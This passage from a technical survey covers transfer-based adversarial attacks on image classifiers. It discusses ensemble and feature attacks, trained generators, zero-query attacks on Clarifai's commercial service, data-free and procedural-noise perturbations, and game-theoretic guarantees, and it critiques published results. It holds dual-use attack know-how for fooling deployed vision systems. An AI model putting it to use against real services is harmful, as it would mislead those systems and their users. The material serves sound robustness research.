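The untargeted improvement is especially convincing because the changes were smaller, with a root-mean-square size of about 17 brightness levels instead of 23. For targeted attacks, the size rose from 23 to about 30, so the two columns are not fully comparable. But larger changes alone probably don't explain the targeted improvement, because they didn't help targeted examples made on a single network transfer.

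Targeted attacks transferred much better to the three ResNets than to VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. When the target was a ResNet, the surrogates included the other two ResNets, so part of the success probably came from similar architectures.

The four surrogates did not all give the chosen label either. Success rates on individual surrogates ranged from 63% to 99%, because the attack only raises their average probability for that label. If one of two models gives the label a probability of 0.98 and the other gives it 0.02, the average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Averaging the two models' losses instead gives 1.97, most of it from the second model. Later work introduced this averaged loss, along with a version that averages the models' scores before they are converted to probabilities.

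Liu and colleagues also found that a single gradient step was not enough for targeted attacks, even on an ensemble. The gradients of different ImageNet networks were nearly perpendicular, so following their average made limited progress on any one network. Moving in a single direction also reaches few labels. In the plane around the anemone fish image, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so an attacker restricted to that plane could not have reached most target labels. Recomputing the gradient after each step lets the attack leave the plane.

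Wang and colleagues tried a similar ensemble attack on newer targets, with ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates. Untargeted examples fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate. The best ensemble method, MBA, which also samples many slightly different versions of the surrogates' parameters, reached 71.0%.

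They conclude that methods that adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients outperform simple averaging, but their figures give little support for this. On the transformers, three of the four methods they cite did about as well as simple averaging, with averages of 55.3%, 54.2% and 54.1%, and the fourth did much worse, at 39.7%. Adding different models helped far more than adjusting weights or gradients.

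### The zero-query attack on Clarifai

Liu and colleagues then tested their examples on Clarifai's commercial image classifier. They knew nothing about its architecture or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They didn't query it while making the examples, so this was a zero-knowledge attack.

They sent Clarifai 200 altered images made on VGG-16 and 200 made on an ensemble of four networks. Half of each set were targeted examples and half were untargeted. Most of the untargeted examples in both sets succeeded. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the original content for 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on the ensemble, but it returned labels close to the chosen one for only 2% and 18%.

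The 18% that Liu and colleagues reported, which Ilyas and colleagues contrasted with their own query-based results, is not an ordinary targeted success rate. Clarifai's labels differed from those used to set the targets, so Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether its answers were close enough. For example, when the target for an image of a pug was "sea lion", Clarifai's labels included "sea seal", "ocean" and "head". The rate might have been lower under a stricter test, or higher if the labels had matched.

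The transfer attack did worse even though it made larger changes to the images. The targeted ensemble examples had a root-mean-square change of about 31 brightness levels, while Ilyas and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to about 13. The experiment showed that a targeted attack can sometimes work on an unknown commercial model without queries, but an attacker who needed a particular result would usually have failed.

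### Internal features and trained generators

The attacks described so far change the surrogate's final output. Others change the activations in its internal layers, on the theory that different networks detect similar features even if they combine them differently.

The feature importance-aware attack, or FIA, first estimates how much each internal unit contributes to the correct label. It hides random parts of the image, computes the gradient of the output with respect to each unit, and averages the results over many such copies. If wⱼ is this average for unit j and hⱼ(x') is the unit's activity, the attack minimises

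Σⱼ wⱼ · hⱼ(x').

This weakens features that support the correct label and strengthens those that count against it. Because the average is taken over many partly hidden copies of the image, features that matter in only one of them get little weight.

FIA averaged 39.4% in the benchmark, only five points more than momentum alone. Another feature attack, YAILA, averaged 30.2%, so targeting internal layers does not guarantee better transfer. The best two, BFA and P2FA, each averaged about 80%. BFA tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models are likely to share, and concentrates on the shared ones.

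A different way to avoid fitting one image too closely is to train a network, called a generator, that produces adversarial changes for any image. Training still requires a surrogate, but afterwards the generator can alter a new image in a single pass. One method, LTP, trains the generator G to maximise

E[ distance between h(Π(G(x))) and h(x) ],

where h(x) is the activity of the surrogate's internal features and Π keeps the result within the budget. The average covers many training images, so the generator has to find changes that work on all kinds of pictures.

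LTP averaged 87.5%, with 99.0% on the three convolutional networks and 78.9% on the transformers. Other generators did much worse. DiffAttack, which is designed to make changes look natural, averaged 45.2%. This difference partly reflects their aims, since an attacker may still prefer a method that gives up some success for a less visible change.

Training a generator against several surrogates can also help. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trained one against four ImageNet networks and found that it transferred better to classifiers of other kinds of images than one trained against VGG-16 alone. With a budget of 10/255, the four-network generator reduced a bird classifier's accuracy to 29.15%. A classifier of house numbers, whose images have much less in common with ImageNet's, was still 85.85% accurate.

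### Changing the surrogate

An attacker can also modify the surrogate so that its gradients transfer better, even if this makes it a worse classifier. Some methods change only how the attacker computes the gradient. A ResNet, for example, consists of blocks that add a correction F(z) to their input z, so that

output = z + F(z), and its slope is 1 + F'(z).

A residual block outputs z + F(z), so its derivative is 1 + F'(z). The 1 comes from the skip connection, which passes the input on unchanged. The skip gradient method reduces the weight of F'(z), so a larger share of the gradient comes through the skip connections. It needs no further training and averaged 47.2%, compared with 34.3% for the unmodified surrogate with momentum.

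Training the surrogate further can help more. The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) trains it so that its gradients point towards changes that make an image less typical of its class in the real data. DRA averaged 88.2%, the best result for a modified ResNet-50. This fits the view that transferable examples exploit fragile but useful features of the data.

Attackers can also start with an adversarially trained model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* had reported that such models make better surrogates, and Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa tested this in a large comparison, *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025). They collected standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. In the main experiment, they used both versions of four small architectures as surrogates and both versions of eight larger ones as targets.

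They made untargeted MIG examples from 2,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The adversarially trained surrogates had an advantage of about six percentage points against standard targets and 35 points against adversarially trained targets. An attacker who doesn't know how the owner trained the target would therefore do better, on average, with an adversarially trained surrogate.

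Some pairs of closely related models were exceptions. Examples from a standard DenseNet121 reduced a standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.45%, while examples from an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 11.95%. The same happened with EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and with two sizes of ViT. A close match in architecture can matter more than robust training, but a zero-knowledge attacker cannot rely on having one.

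Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes models rely on recognisable parts of objects, which other models also use. In their example, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and the background. This explanation fits the results, but a few example images aren't enough to show that these features caused the better transfer.

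Part of the 35-point advantage may also come from the shared training method. All the adversarially trained models were trained to resist the same kind of attack, with changes of up to 2/255, which may have given them similar weaknesses. The test attack used changes eight times larger, so the 13.16% does not show that adversarial training failed within the range it was meant to cover.

### The main methods compared

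The next table compares leading untargeted methods from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, all at ε = 16/255 against undefended ImageNet networks. The first six use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues also give ResNet-50 as the default for generators but don't state LTP's surrogate separately.

| Method | Main idea | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step gradient-sign | None | 29.3% | 12.3% |
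| Momentum | Running total of gradients | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| MEF | Flat regions of high loss | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | Random transformations | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| BFA | Internal features | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| DRA | Further training of the surrogate | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| LTP | Trained generator | 99.0% | 78.9% |
| MBA, four surrogates | Ensemble | Used as surrogates | 71.0% |

The best methods now fool other undefended networks almost as often as they fool the surrogate. However, these networks all share ImageNet's labels, and hidden overlap of this kind helps the attacker. Results on commercial services and defended models can be very different.

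The table is also a poor guide to which idea works best. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing families directly, because attackers can combine methods from different families. Most of these methods already include momentum, for instance, and an attacker could use OPS on an ensemble of adversarially trained surrogates. The benchmark did not test combinations across families, so these figures may understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

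### The targeted gap now

Targeted attacks have improved considerably since 2016, but their results depend much more on the method. Wang and colleagues used the same budget and allowed 300 steps instead of ten. With a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, L2T produced the chosen label in an average of 77.6% of cases across the seven undefended networks, ranging from 41.5% on ViT to 93.6% on Visformer. Liu and colleagues' single-surrogate attacks had reached at most 4%, even though their changes were probably larger.

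Methods designed for targeted attacks also did much better than the early ones:

- Clean feature mixup averaged 47.6%. It mixes features from unaltered images into the surrogate's internal layers, so the attack has to work despite this interference.
- The Everywhere attack, at 54.0%, spreads evidence for the chosen label across many parts of the image, so that it doesn't depend on where the target looks.
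- M3D, a trained generator, reached 61.9%. During training it has to satisfy two classifiers and keep the disagreement between them small.

Success with untargeted attacks does not guarantee success with targeted ones. OPS, the best untargeted method, succeeded 96.5% of the time on average when any wrong label counted, but only 23.7% when it had to produce a particular one. The basic ensemble attack's targeted success rate was below 1% on each of the transformers. The improvement since 2016 therefore comes from particular methods, and an attacker who repeated Liu and colleagues' approach on newer targets might fail almost completely.

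The L2T result also needs some caution. L2T scored 24 points higher than the Everywhere attack, but the benchmark's text describes Everywhere as the best method of its kind and does not discuss L2T's higher score. L2T was originally an untargeted method, and the other untargeted methods based on transformations did far worse when adapted to targeted attacks. An independent test would show whether L2T's advantage can be reproduced.

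On present evidence, targeted transfer between undefended ImageNet networks is no longer rare but still less reliable than untargeted transfer. Defences can almost eliminate targeted transfer. L2T's targeted success rate on an adversarially trained network was only 0.2%.

### Equal steps or equal time?

Researchers usually compare attacks after the same number of steps. This can be misleading, because a step may require a single gradient in one attack and an average of gradients over many transformed copies of the input in another. An attacker who cannot query the target is more likely to care about total running time.

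Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks on DenseNet201, first giving each attack 100 steps and then giving each 30 minutes per batch of images. After 100 steps, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, so it completed more steps in 30 minutes and did better under the time limit.

Stopping too early had an even larger effect. MIDI-FGSM's success rate was below 20% after the usual 40 steps but rose to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. It reached that level before Admix-FGSM, which needs more computation, had finished 40 steps, so comparing the two only at 40 steps would greatly understate MIDI-FGSM's success rate.

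Running time also has drawbacks as a measure. It depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, so results from different laboratories are hard to compare. Suya and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that time is closer to what matters to an attacker. They recommend running each attack until its success rate stops rising and using running time to make comparisons between attacks fair.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark fixes the number of steps, so some of its slower methods may lead partly because they use more computation, and some of the faster ones might improve if given the same amount of time. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks achieve their success by using more computation, and recommend that papers report how much they use.

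They identify two other details that can change a result. The first is rounding, since some studies test altered images without the rounding that would occur if they were saved as ordinary image files. The second is the version of the pretrained weights, because newer versions of some popular ResNets are more robust than older ones with the same name. A reported success rate on "ResNet-50" therefore needs to include the version of the weights.

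The budget matters more than either of these. Suya and colleagues report that nearly every attack succeeds almost all the time against standard models when the budget is large enough. When they halved it to 8/255, success rates sometimes fell below 60%. Comparisons that use smaller budgets or targeted attacks are more informative because they make it easier to see when one method is better than another.

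### Choosing an example without feedback

Even with a good method, an attacker has to decide when to stop and which example to send. An attack that takes hundreds of steps produces hundreds of candidates for each image, and different surrogates or random transformations produce more. Researchers can test all of them on the target, but a zero-knowledge attacker has to choose without testing any.

Suya and colleagues found that stopping an attack as soon as the example fools the surrogate is much too early. In their targeted tests on DenseNet201, the success rate on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while the rate on the target was still low and kept rising for a long time.

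Waiting until the surrogates' loss stops improving works better in some cases. In the targeted test, the loss was still falling slightly when success on the target levelled off after roughly 500 to 750 seconds, so waiting longer would have taken more time without lowering success much. But the rule fails on the adversarially trained target for which success peaked after about ten steps, because waiting longer would have produced a worse example. Suya and colleagues therefore advise against relying on either signal and leave finding a better one to future work.

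The attacker can still try the candidates on a stand-in for the target, a model kept out of the attack. Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of fooling the target. Suppose also that the stand-in is fooled by 70% of the candidates that would fool the target and by 30% of the others. A candidate that fools the stand-in then has a

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 37%

chance of fooling the target. The test nearly doubles the attacker's chances, but the example will still probably fail. If the attacker could instead try ten independent candidates on the target, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

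The gain is smaller if the stand-in does not resemble the target. An attacker who tests thousands of candidates on one stand-in may also overfit again, by choosing a candidate that exploits that model's peculiarities. Using several stand-ins with different architectures and training methods reduces this risk but leaves fewer models for building the attack.

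## Attacks without a pretrained model for the task

Most of the attacks on ImageNet networks described so far used a surrogate trained for the target's own task on over a million labelled photographs. For many tasks, an attacker can neither download such a model nor collect the data to train one. Researchers have studied attackers who lack the pretrained model, the target's labels, any data at all, or any model at all. Untargeted attacks still work to some extent in each of these cases, but mainly with large perturbations and against undefended targets.

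### Twenty images from two classes

Li and colleagues gave the attacker 20 labelled images from two ImageNet classes, including the image under attack. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images tends to memorise them instead of learning what separates the classes. Even with the usual precautions against overfitting, networks of two standard designs correctly classified only 68% and 64% of new images from the two classes, compared with 50% for guessing.

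Li and colleagues therefore used an auto-encoder, a network with two halves. The encoder, Enc, turns an image into a compact code, and the decoder, Dec, turns the code back into an image. The usual training minimises the average of

‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x‖²,

the squared difference between the output and the original. Such a network overfits less, but nothing in its training makes it distinguish one class from another.

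Their solution was to change what the network has to draw. They picked one image from each class at random as its prototype, x⁽⁰⁾ or x⁽¹⁾, and trained the network to turn every image into the prototype of its class:

minimise the average of ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x⁽ʸ⁾‖².

If the classes are goldfinches and tractors, every goldfinch image must come out as the same goldfinch image, so the encoder has to learn what distinguishes the two classes. The best version had 20 decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes. Two other versions need no labels. One trains the network to turn rotated images upright, and the other trains it to reassemble images cut into four shuffled tiles.

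An auto-encoder has no label scores for the attacker to lower, so Li and colleagues derived them from distances:

p(y|x) = exp(−λ · ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x⁽ʸ⁾‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−λ · ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x⁽ʲ⁾‖²),

where λ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The attacker first takes 200 gradient-sign steps that push the output away from the correct prototype and towards the other one. Another 100 steps use the intermediate-level attack, or ILA, which looks at how the first attack changed the encoder's code and pushes the code further in the same direction.

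The table gives the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks on the altered images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The networks classified 87.55% of the unaltered images correctly.

| Surrogate | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | 81.64% | 81.29% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder, 20 images | 65.13% | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder, shuffled tiles | 54.41% | 46.04% |
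| Auto-encoder, rotated images | 53.43% | 45.35% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, one decoder | 45.73% | 33.94% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, 20 decoders | 43.11% | 31.26% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, 1.2 million images | 39.24% | 36.26% |

An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images was almost useless as a surrogate, but auto-encoders trained on the same images produced strong attacks. The training task therefore matters a great deal when data are scarce. The auto-encoder attack still worked reasonably well with 10 images, or even 2.

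Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial celebrity-recognition service from Clarifai, training each surrogate on ten photographs of two people. The service's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40% at ε = 0.1 and to 33.67% at ε = 0.08. When the surrogate was ArcFace, a face-recognition network trained on millions of images, accuracy fell to 14.29% and 21.85%, respectively. The small surrogates were nearly as effective as ArcFace at ε = 0.1 but about 12 points worse at ε = 0.08.

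### Did 20 images really beat 1.2 million?

At ε = 0.1, the best auto-encoder beat the pretrained ResNet-50 on seven of the eight targets, but at ε = 0.08 it did so on only two. The result therefore depends on a budget larger than most attacks on photographs allow, and Li and colleagues note that a budget of 0.1 can leave visible marks like moiré patterns.

Li and colleagues also attacked the two surrogates differently, using ILA on the auto-encoders but only the plain gradient-sign attack, for 300 steps, on the ResNet-50. ILA was designed to improve transfer from ordinary classifiers, so it might have helped the ResNet-50 too. They report no result for the ResNet-50 with ILA or for the prototype auto-encoders without it, so readers can't tell how much of the five-point lead came from the surrogate.

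One of their additional tests suggests that ILA caused much of the drop in accuracy. When they skipped the 200 gradient-sign steps and used a natural image from the other class to give ILA a direction, the targets' accuracy was 32.47%, about a point higher than with the full attack.

Plain gradient-sign steps are also a weak way to use a pretrained model, as Wang and colleagues' benchmark showed. An attacker who has such a model should still use it, but with a better method.

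The comparison with the ordinary classifier is more convincing. When Li and colleagues replaced ILA with a better attack on internal features, the prototype auto-encoder reduced the targets' accuracy to 28.82%, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same few images was still a poor surrogate and reduced it only to 77.39%.

The method requires training a new surrogate for each photograph, for up to 15,000 rounds. It also requires suitable images. In these experiments they came from ImageNet's validation set, which has the same sources and labels as the targets' training data, so an attacker with 20 roughly similar pictures from elsewhere might do worse.

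### Attacking only the first layers

Sun and colleagues showed that an ordinary classifier trained on little data can still be useful to an attacker who uses only its first layers. The first layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures. Earlier research had found that a network can learn these layers from very few images if it trains on many altered copies of those images. The later layers, which combine the patterns into objects, need far more data.

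They trained a small ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, about one for each label. It classified only 2.36% of new images correctly, so its output was nearly worthless. The attack instead picks a guide image x_g from another class and alters the original until the two look alike to the first layers, φ:

minimise over x' the distance between φ(x_g) and φ(x'), with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The surrogate's first layers still differ from the target's. Sun and colleagues handled this by treating an error in the weights as an error in the input. If the target's first-layer weights are w + wA, where A is an unknown matrix, then

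(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax).

The target's first layer therefore responds to x as the surrogate's would respond to a slightly different image. The attacker doesn't know A, so the improved attack looks for an x' that works even after the worst small changes to both images:

minimise over x' the maximum over Δ₁ and Δ₂ of the distance between φ(x_g + Δ₁) and φ(x' + Δ₂).

Sun and colleagues call this Error TransFormer (ETF). It resembles the attacks that search for flat regions of high loss, but it makes the extra changes for a different reason, which is to represent a badly trained surrogate.

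The next table shows the average accuracy of seven undefended ImageNet networks, which was 66.99% on unaltered images. All four attacks used PGD.

| What the attacker used | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a surrogate trained on 1,000 images | 58.8% | 50.31% |
| Its first layers | 47.58% | 26.69% |
| Its first layers, with ETF | 42.61% | 17.37% |
| Output of a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet | 23.69% | 14.25% |

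At ε = 0.1, ETF came within about three percentage points of an attack with the full training data, the result Sun and colleagues emphasise, but at ε = 0.05 the gap was 19 points. Even at the larger budget, adding random resizing to the full-data attack reduced the targets' accuracy to 9.74%, nearly eight points lower than ETF did. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the results from good and poor surrogates differ much less at a large budget.

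Sun and colleagues also report that ETF greatly improves on Li and colleagues' attack, which they say reduces average accuracy to 29.29%. Li and colleagues had published almost exactly that figure for the same seven architectures, but they tested on different images, on which the unattacked networks scored about 87%. Sun and colleagues appear to have copied the results instead of running the attack on their own images. Li and colleagues' attack left about 34% of the original accuracy and ETF left about 26%, so ETF may still be better, but the two percentages come from different tests. ETF also had 1,000 images, while Li and colleagues' attack had 20.

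The labels mattered little. A surrogate trained on the same 1,000 images without labels reduced accuracy to 18.08%, less than a percentage point higher than with labels. A ResNet-50 trained on STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs, reduced it to 15.96%. STL-10's images originally came from ImageNet, so this result does not show how well the attack would work with images from another source, although Sun and colleagues treat it as a test with data from outside the target's distribution.

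The order of the attacks changed when the target was adversarially trained. One ResNet-50, trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, classified 55.62% of unaltered images correctly. At ε = 0.1, the full-data attack reduced this only to 48.11%, while ETF reduced it to 29.13%. Sun and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Awad and colleagues later found in their larger comparison that ordinary ImageNet classifiers are poor surrogates for adversarially trained targets. One possible explanation is that the two kinds of model are more alike in their first layers than in their outputs.

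### A surrogate from another field

An attacker may have plenty of data and a good model, but for the wrong task. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues trained generators on paintings, comics and chest X-rays, then used them to alter ImageNet photographs. Success rates reached as high as about 99% at a perturbation budget of 10/255 (about 0.04).

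In the experiments behind the headline figure, the generator trained on images from another field, but it learned to fool classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker therefore had a surrogate for the target's own task, with the target's labels, and lacked only ImageNet's pictures. The result shows that paintings can replace photographs when training a generator, which is useful to an attacker but much less surprising than an attack without any knowledge of photographs would be.

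Naseer and colleagues also ran the harder test, in which the surrogate was ChexNet, a network that diagnoses chest X-rays. The generator tried to increase the loss

L = cross-entropy( D(x') − D(x), y ),

where D(x) is the classifier's output for an image. Subtracting the output for the unaltered image makes the generator pursue the change in the classifier's answer, not just a low score for the correct label. The table shows how often the altered images changed the target's label at ε = 10/255, compared with random noise of the same maximum size.

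| Source of the change | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

When the surrogate and the generator were both trained on X-rays, the attack on ResNet-50 beat noise by only four percentage points. Training the generator on comics instead, with the same X-ray surrogate, raised this margin to nearly 16 points. The generator's training images can therefore matter even when the surrogate was not trained on images of that kind.

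Noise is an important comparison because it becomes effective by itself as the budget grows. At a budget of 32/255 (about 0.13), noise changed ResNet-50's label 47.21% of the time, and the comics generator changed it 71.91% of the time. Without the noise baseline, a reader might attribute the full 71.91% to the attack.

### Choosing a label that the surrogate does not have

A targeted attack normally raises the surrogate's score for the chosen label, which is impossible if the surrogate has no such label. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues used a related label instead. For example, to make a target model classify an image as a snake, they altered the image so that surrogates never trained on snakes would classify it as a lizard.

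The researchers sorted 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad categories and divided these into two groups of 15. They trained the surrogate models on one group and the target models on the other, so the surrogates and targets shared no labels or images. They tested each attack on six target architectures, using two surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

One attack raised the surrogates' scores for the substitute label directly. The other worked on their internal features. For this, Inkawhich and colleagues trained small additional models that estimate, from the features h_l(x') at layer l, the probability that the image belongs to the substitute class y_s. The attack then maximised the average over several layers of

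p(y_s | h_l(x')) + η · ‖h_l(x') − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖.

The first term makes the features look like those of the substitute class. The second, weighted by η, moves them away from the original image's features. The table gives targeted success rates, averaged over the six targets, for five of the eleven pairs in the easier of two tests.

| Chosen label | Substitute label | Attack on scores | Attack on features |
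|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (either of two kinds) | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The feature attack did much better on most pairs, probably because the surrogates' exact boundaries between their own labels don't matter when the target model has different labels. In the harder test, where the two groups had less in common, its best results were 44.8% when trains substituted for large vehicles and 44.4% when insects substituted for spiders.

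Inkawhich and colleagues also used surrogates trained on ImageNet, which mostly labels objects, to attack classifiers trained on Places365, which labels scenes. When "mountain tent" stood in for "campsite", the feature attack produced the chosen label 59.5% of the time, but when "geyser" stood in for "hot spring", it did so only 6.6% of the time. Attacks that missed the chosen label still usually caused an error, and across the 20 pairs in this experiment, the targets misclassified between about 75% and 95% of the altered images.

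These results are not quite zero-knowledge, because the researchers queried a target model to find good substitutes. They gave it unaltered images from the surrogates' classes and recorded the labels it returned. If it often labeled pictures of lizards "snake", lizard was a promising substitute. They needed only the labels, and did this once, before making any adversarial examples.

An attacker might be able to guess many of the pairs, since most were intuitive and the pattern stayed much the same across target architectures. Someone who guessed that a lizard could stand in for a snake would make exactly the same adversarial image as someone who had checked. It would be harder to guess which pairs to avoid. Boats and large vehicles were also closely related according to the target's outputs, yet the attack almost always failed for that pair. Success varied with the starting photograph as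 well. The lizard attack produced "snake" 84% of the time from pictures of monkeys but only 32% from pictures of clothing.

### No images and no model

A universal perturbation is one fixed change, δ, that an attacker can add to many different images. Early methods computed it from a large set of photographs. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) introduced a way to compute it from a network's weights alone. The attacker feeds δ itself into the network, as though it were an image, and makes it excite every layer as strongly as possible. If aₗ(δ) is the average activity of layer l, the attack looks for

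the δ that maximises a₁(δ) · a₂(δ) · … · aₙ(δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

When this change is added to a photograph, it produces so much activity in the network that it can obscure the features needed to recognise the picture. Multiplying the averages keeps the attack from concentrating on one layer, because a low average in any layer lowers the product.

The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that such changes worked on many images and transferred between networks trained on the same data, and even to networks trained on different data. However, Naseer and colleagues rate their transfer as weak and note that they succeed less often than universal perturbations computed from images.

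The method uses no data, but it needs a trained network, whose weights depend on data someone else collected. A zero-knowledge attacker would have to use a surrogate. In practice, "data-free" describes an attacker who has downloaded a model but not its training images. Such an attacker could use any of the stronger attacks on the photograph they already have.

Procedural noise requires neither images nor a model. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, noticed that universal perturbations often look like the artificial textures used in films and games, and tested whether the textures alone would fool a network. They used two kinds:

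- Perlin noise starts with a grid of random slopes and blends them into smooth hills and valleys, S(u, v), where u and v give the position in the image. A sine function, sin(2πφ · S(u, v)), then turns these into sharp bands, with φ controlling how many there are.
- Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch across the image. A few numbers set the width, spacing and direction of the stripes.

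Co and colleagues tried random patterns on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks, one of which had been trained on adversarial examples. On average, a single random pattern fooled the networks on more than half of the photographs, and the best patterns fooled a network on up to 90%. As a baseline, they moved every pixel value by the full budget in a random direction. This fooled the networks far less often, so the arrangement of the changes matters as well as their size.

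The average is the relevant figure for a zero-knowledge attacker, who cannot tell which pattern will work best against the target. Co and colleagues' more powerful attacks search for good patterns by querying the target. They need fewer than ten queries per success on average, but the zero-knowledge setting allows none.

The random stripes that *Square Attack* starts from had a similar effect on VGG-16-BN. Co and colleagues suggest that these patterns exploit simple features, such as edges, that are not specific to any class. This would fit Sun and colleagues' success with the first layers of a network that could barely classify anything. It would also explain why an attacker without a model can cause errors but has little control over which ones.

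### Can an attacker guarantee success?

An experiment can show that an attack worked on eight networks, but not that it will work on a ninth. Bose and colleagues tried to find an attack with a guarantee for every model in some class F, such as all networks of a given design. They describe the problem as a game. A generator g alters images to cause errors, while a classifier f from the class tries to label the altered images correctly. The attacker looks for the solution to

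max over g of min over f in F of E[ L(f, g(x, y, z), y) ],

where L is the classifier's loss, z is a random input that lets the generator vary its changes, and every change must stay within ε. The minimum inside the formula means that the attacker prepares for whichever model in F copes best with the altered images. Any other target in F can only do as badly or worse.

If v is the value of the game and g* is the best generator, then for every model f in F,

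E[ L(f, g*(x, y, z), y) ] ≥ v.

This guarantee covers the average loss but not the number of errors. Suppose there are k labels and F includes a model that always gives each label the same probability. That model's loss is always log k, so v cannot be higher. But a model can classify every image correctly with a loss just below log k on each, if it always gives the correct label slightly more probability than any other. So unless v reaches log k, the guarantee alone does not rule out a target that makes no mistakes.

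Bose and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, under four conditions:

- The loss is convex in the model's outputs, as cross-entropy is.
- The measure of distance is convex, as the largest change to any value is.
- The generator can produce any change within the budget.
- The class F is convex, so a weighted average of two models' outputs is always the output of another model in the class.

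Under these conditions, swapping the maximum and minimum does not change the value. It therefore doesn't matter whether the generator or the classifier commits first, and training them against each other has a well-defined goal.

### The linear case

For linear classifiers with two labels, 1 and −1, Bose and colleagues give the solution exactly. The classifier's score is w · x, and its margin y(w · x) is positive when it is right. The attacker first finds the weights w* that cope best with the attack by minimising

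E[ log(1 + exp(−y(w · x) + ε‖w‖₁)) ],

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If none of the weights in w* is zero, the best generator is

g*(x, y) = x − y · ε · sign(w*).

This is the gradient-sign method applied to the most resistant linear model.

Suppose w* = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1. For an input x = (0.5, 0.8) with label 1, the margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. The generator subtracts 0.1 from the first value and adds 0.1 to the second, giving (0.4, 0.9). The margin is now 2 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the classifier is wrong. The margin falls by ε‖w*‖₁ = 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 for every input, so the classifier gets an altered input wrong if its original margin was below 0.3.

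The generator moves every example with the same label in the same direction, which brings the averages of the two classes closer together. Tramèr and colleagues similarly shifted handwritten 3s and 7s towards each other.

This change does not lower the margin of every linear model. It raises the margin of a target with weights (1, 2) by 0.1, because the generator raised the second value, which counts in favour of the label 1 in this model. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns the average loss on the altered data, and no linear model can have a lower average loss than w*. The average loss of the model with weights (1, 2) must therefore be at least as high, perhaps because the model was already a poor classifier before the data were altered.

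An attacker has little interest in fooling poor classifiers, since nobody is likely to deploy them. Bose and colleagues therefore add a second term to the game,

λ · E[ L(f, x, y) ] over unaltered reference data,

which penalises the classifier for errors on ordinary inputs. With this term, the generator concentrates on models that work. They found it essential for their most effective attacks.

### Why the proof does not cover neural networks

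The convexity condition on F holds for linear classifiers, because the average of two linear functions is linear. It also holds for the class of all possible functions. But it fails for neural networks with a fixed architecture.

A very small network shows why. Let it have one input, one hidden unit and outputs of the form

f(x) = a · max(0, wx + b) + c.

The graph of this function is flat on at least one side, whatever the parameters. The class includes max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose average is |x|/2. No network in the class can produce this average, because it slopes on both sides and would need two hidden units. Averaging the parameters doesn't help, because the weights 1 and −1 average to 0 and the output becomes constant.

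Bose and colleagues do not prove their result for neural networks, but they argue that it should hold approximately because large networks can approximate almost any function and form a nearly convex set. Even so, training might not find the equilibrium, since it is an open question whether gradient methods converge in a game between two neural networks.

An attacker who beats the classifier in the game has therefore proved little. The guarantee concerns the best model in F, but training a network finds only a good one. Even if the classifier mislabels the generator's images, another network with the same architecture and better parameters might label them correctly.

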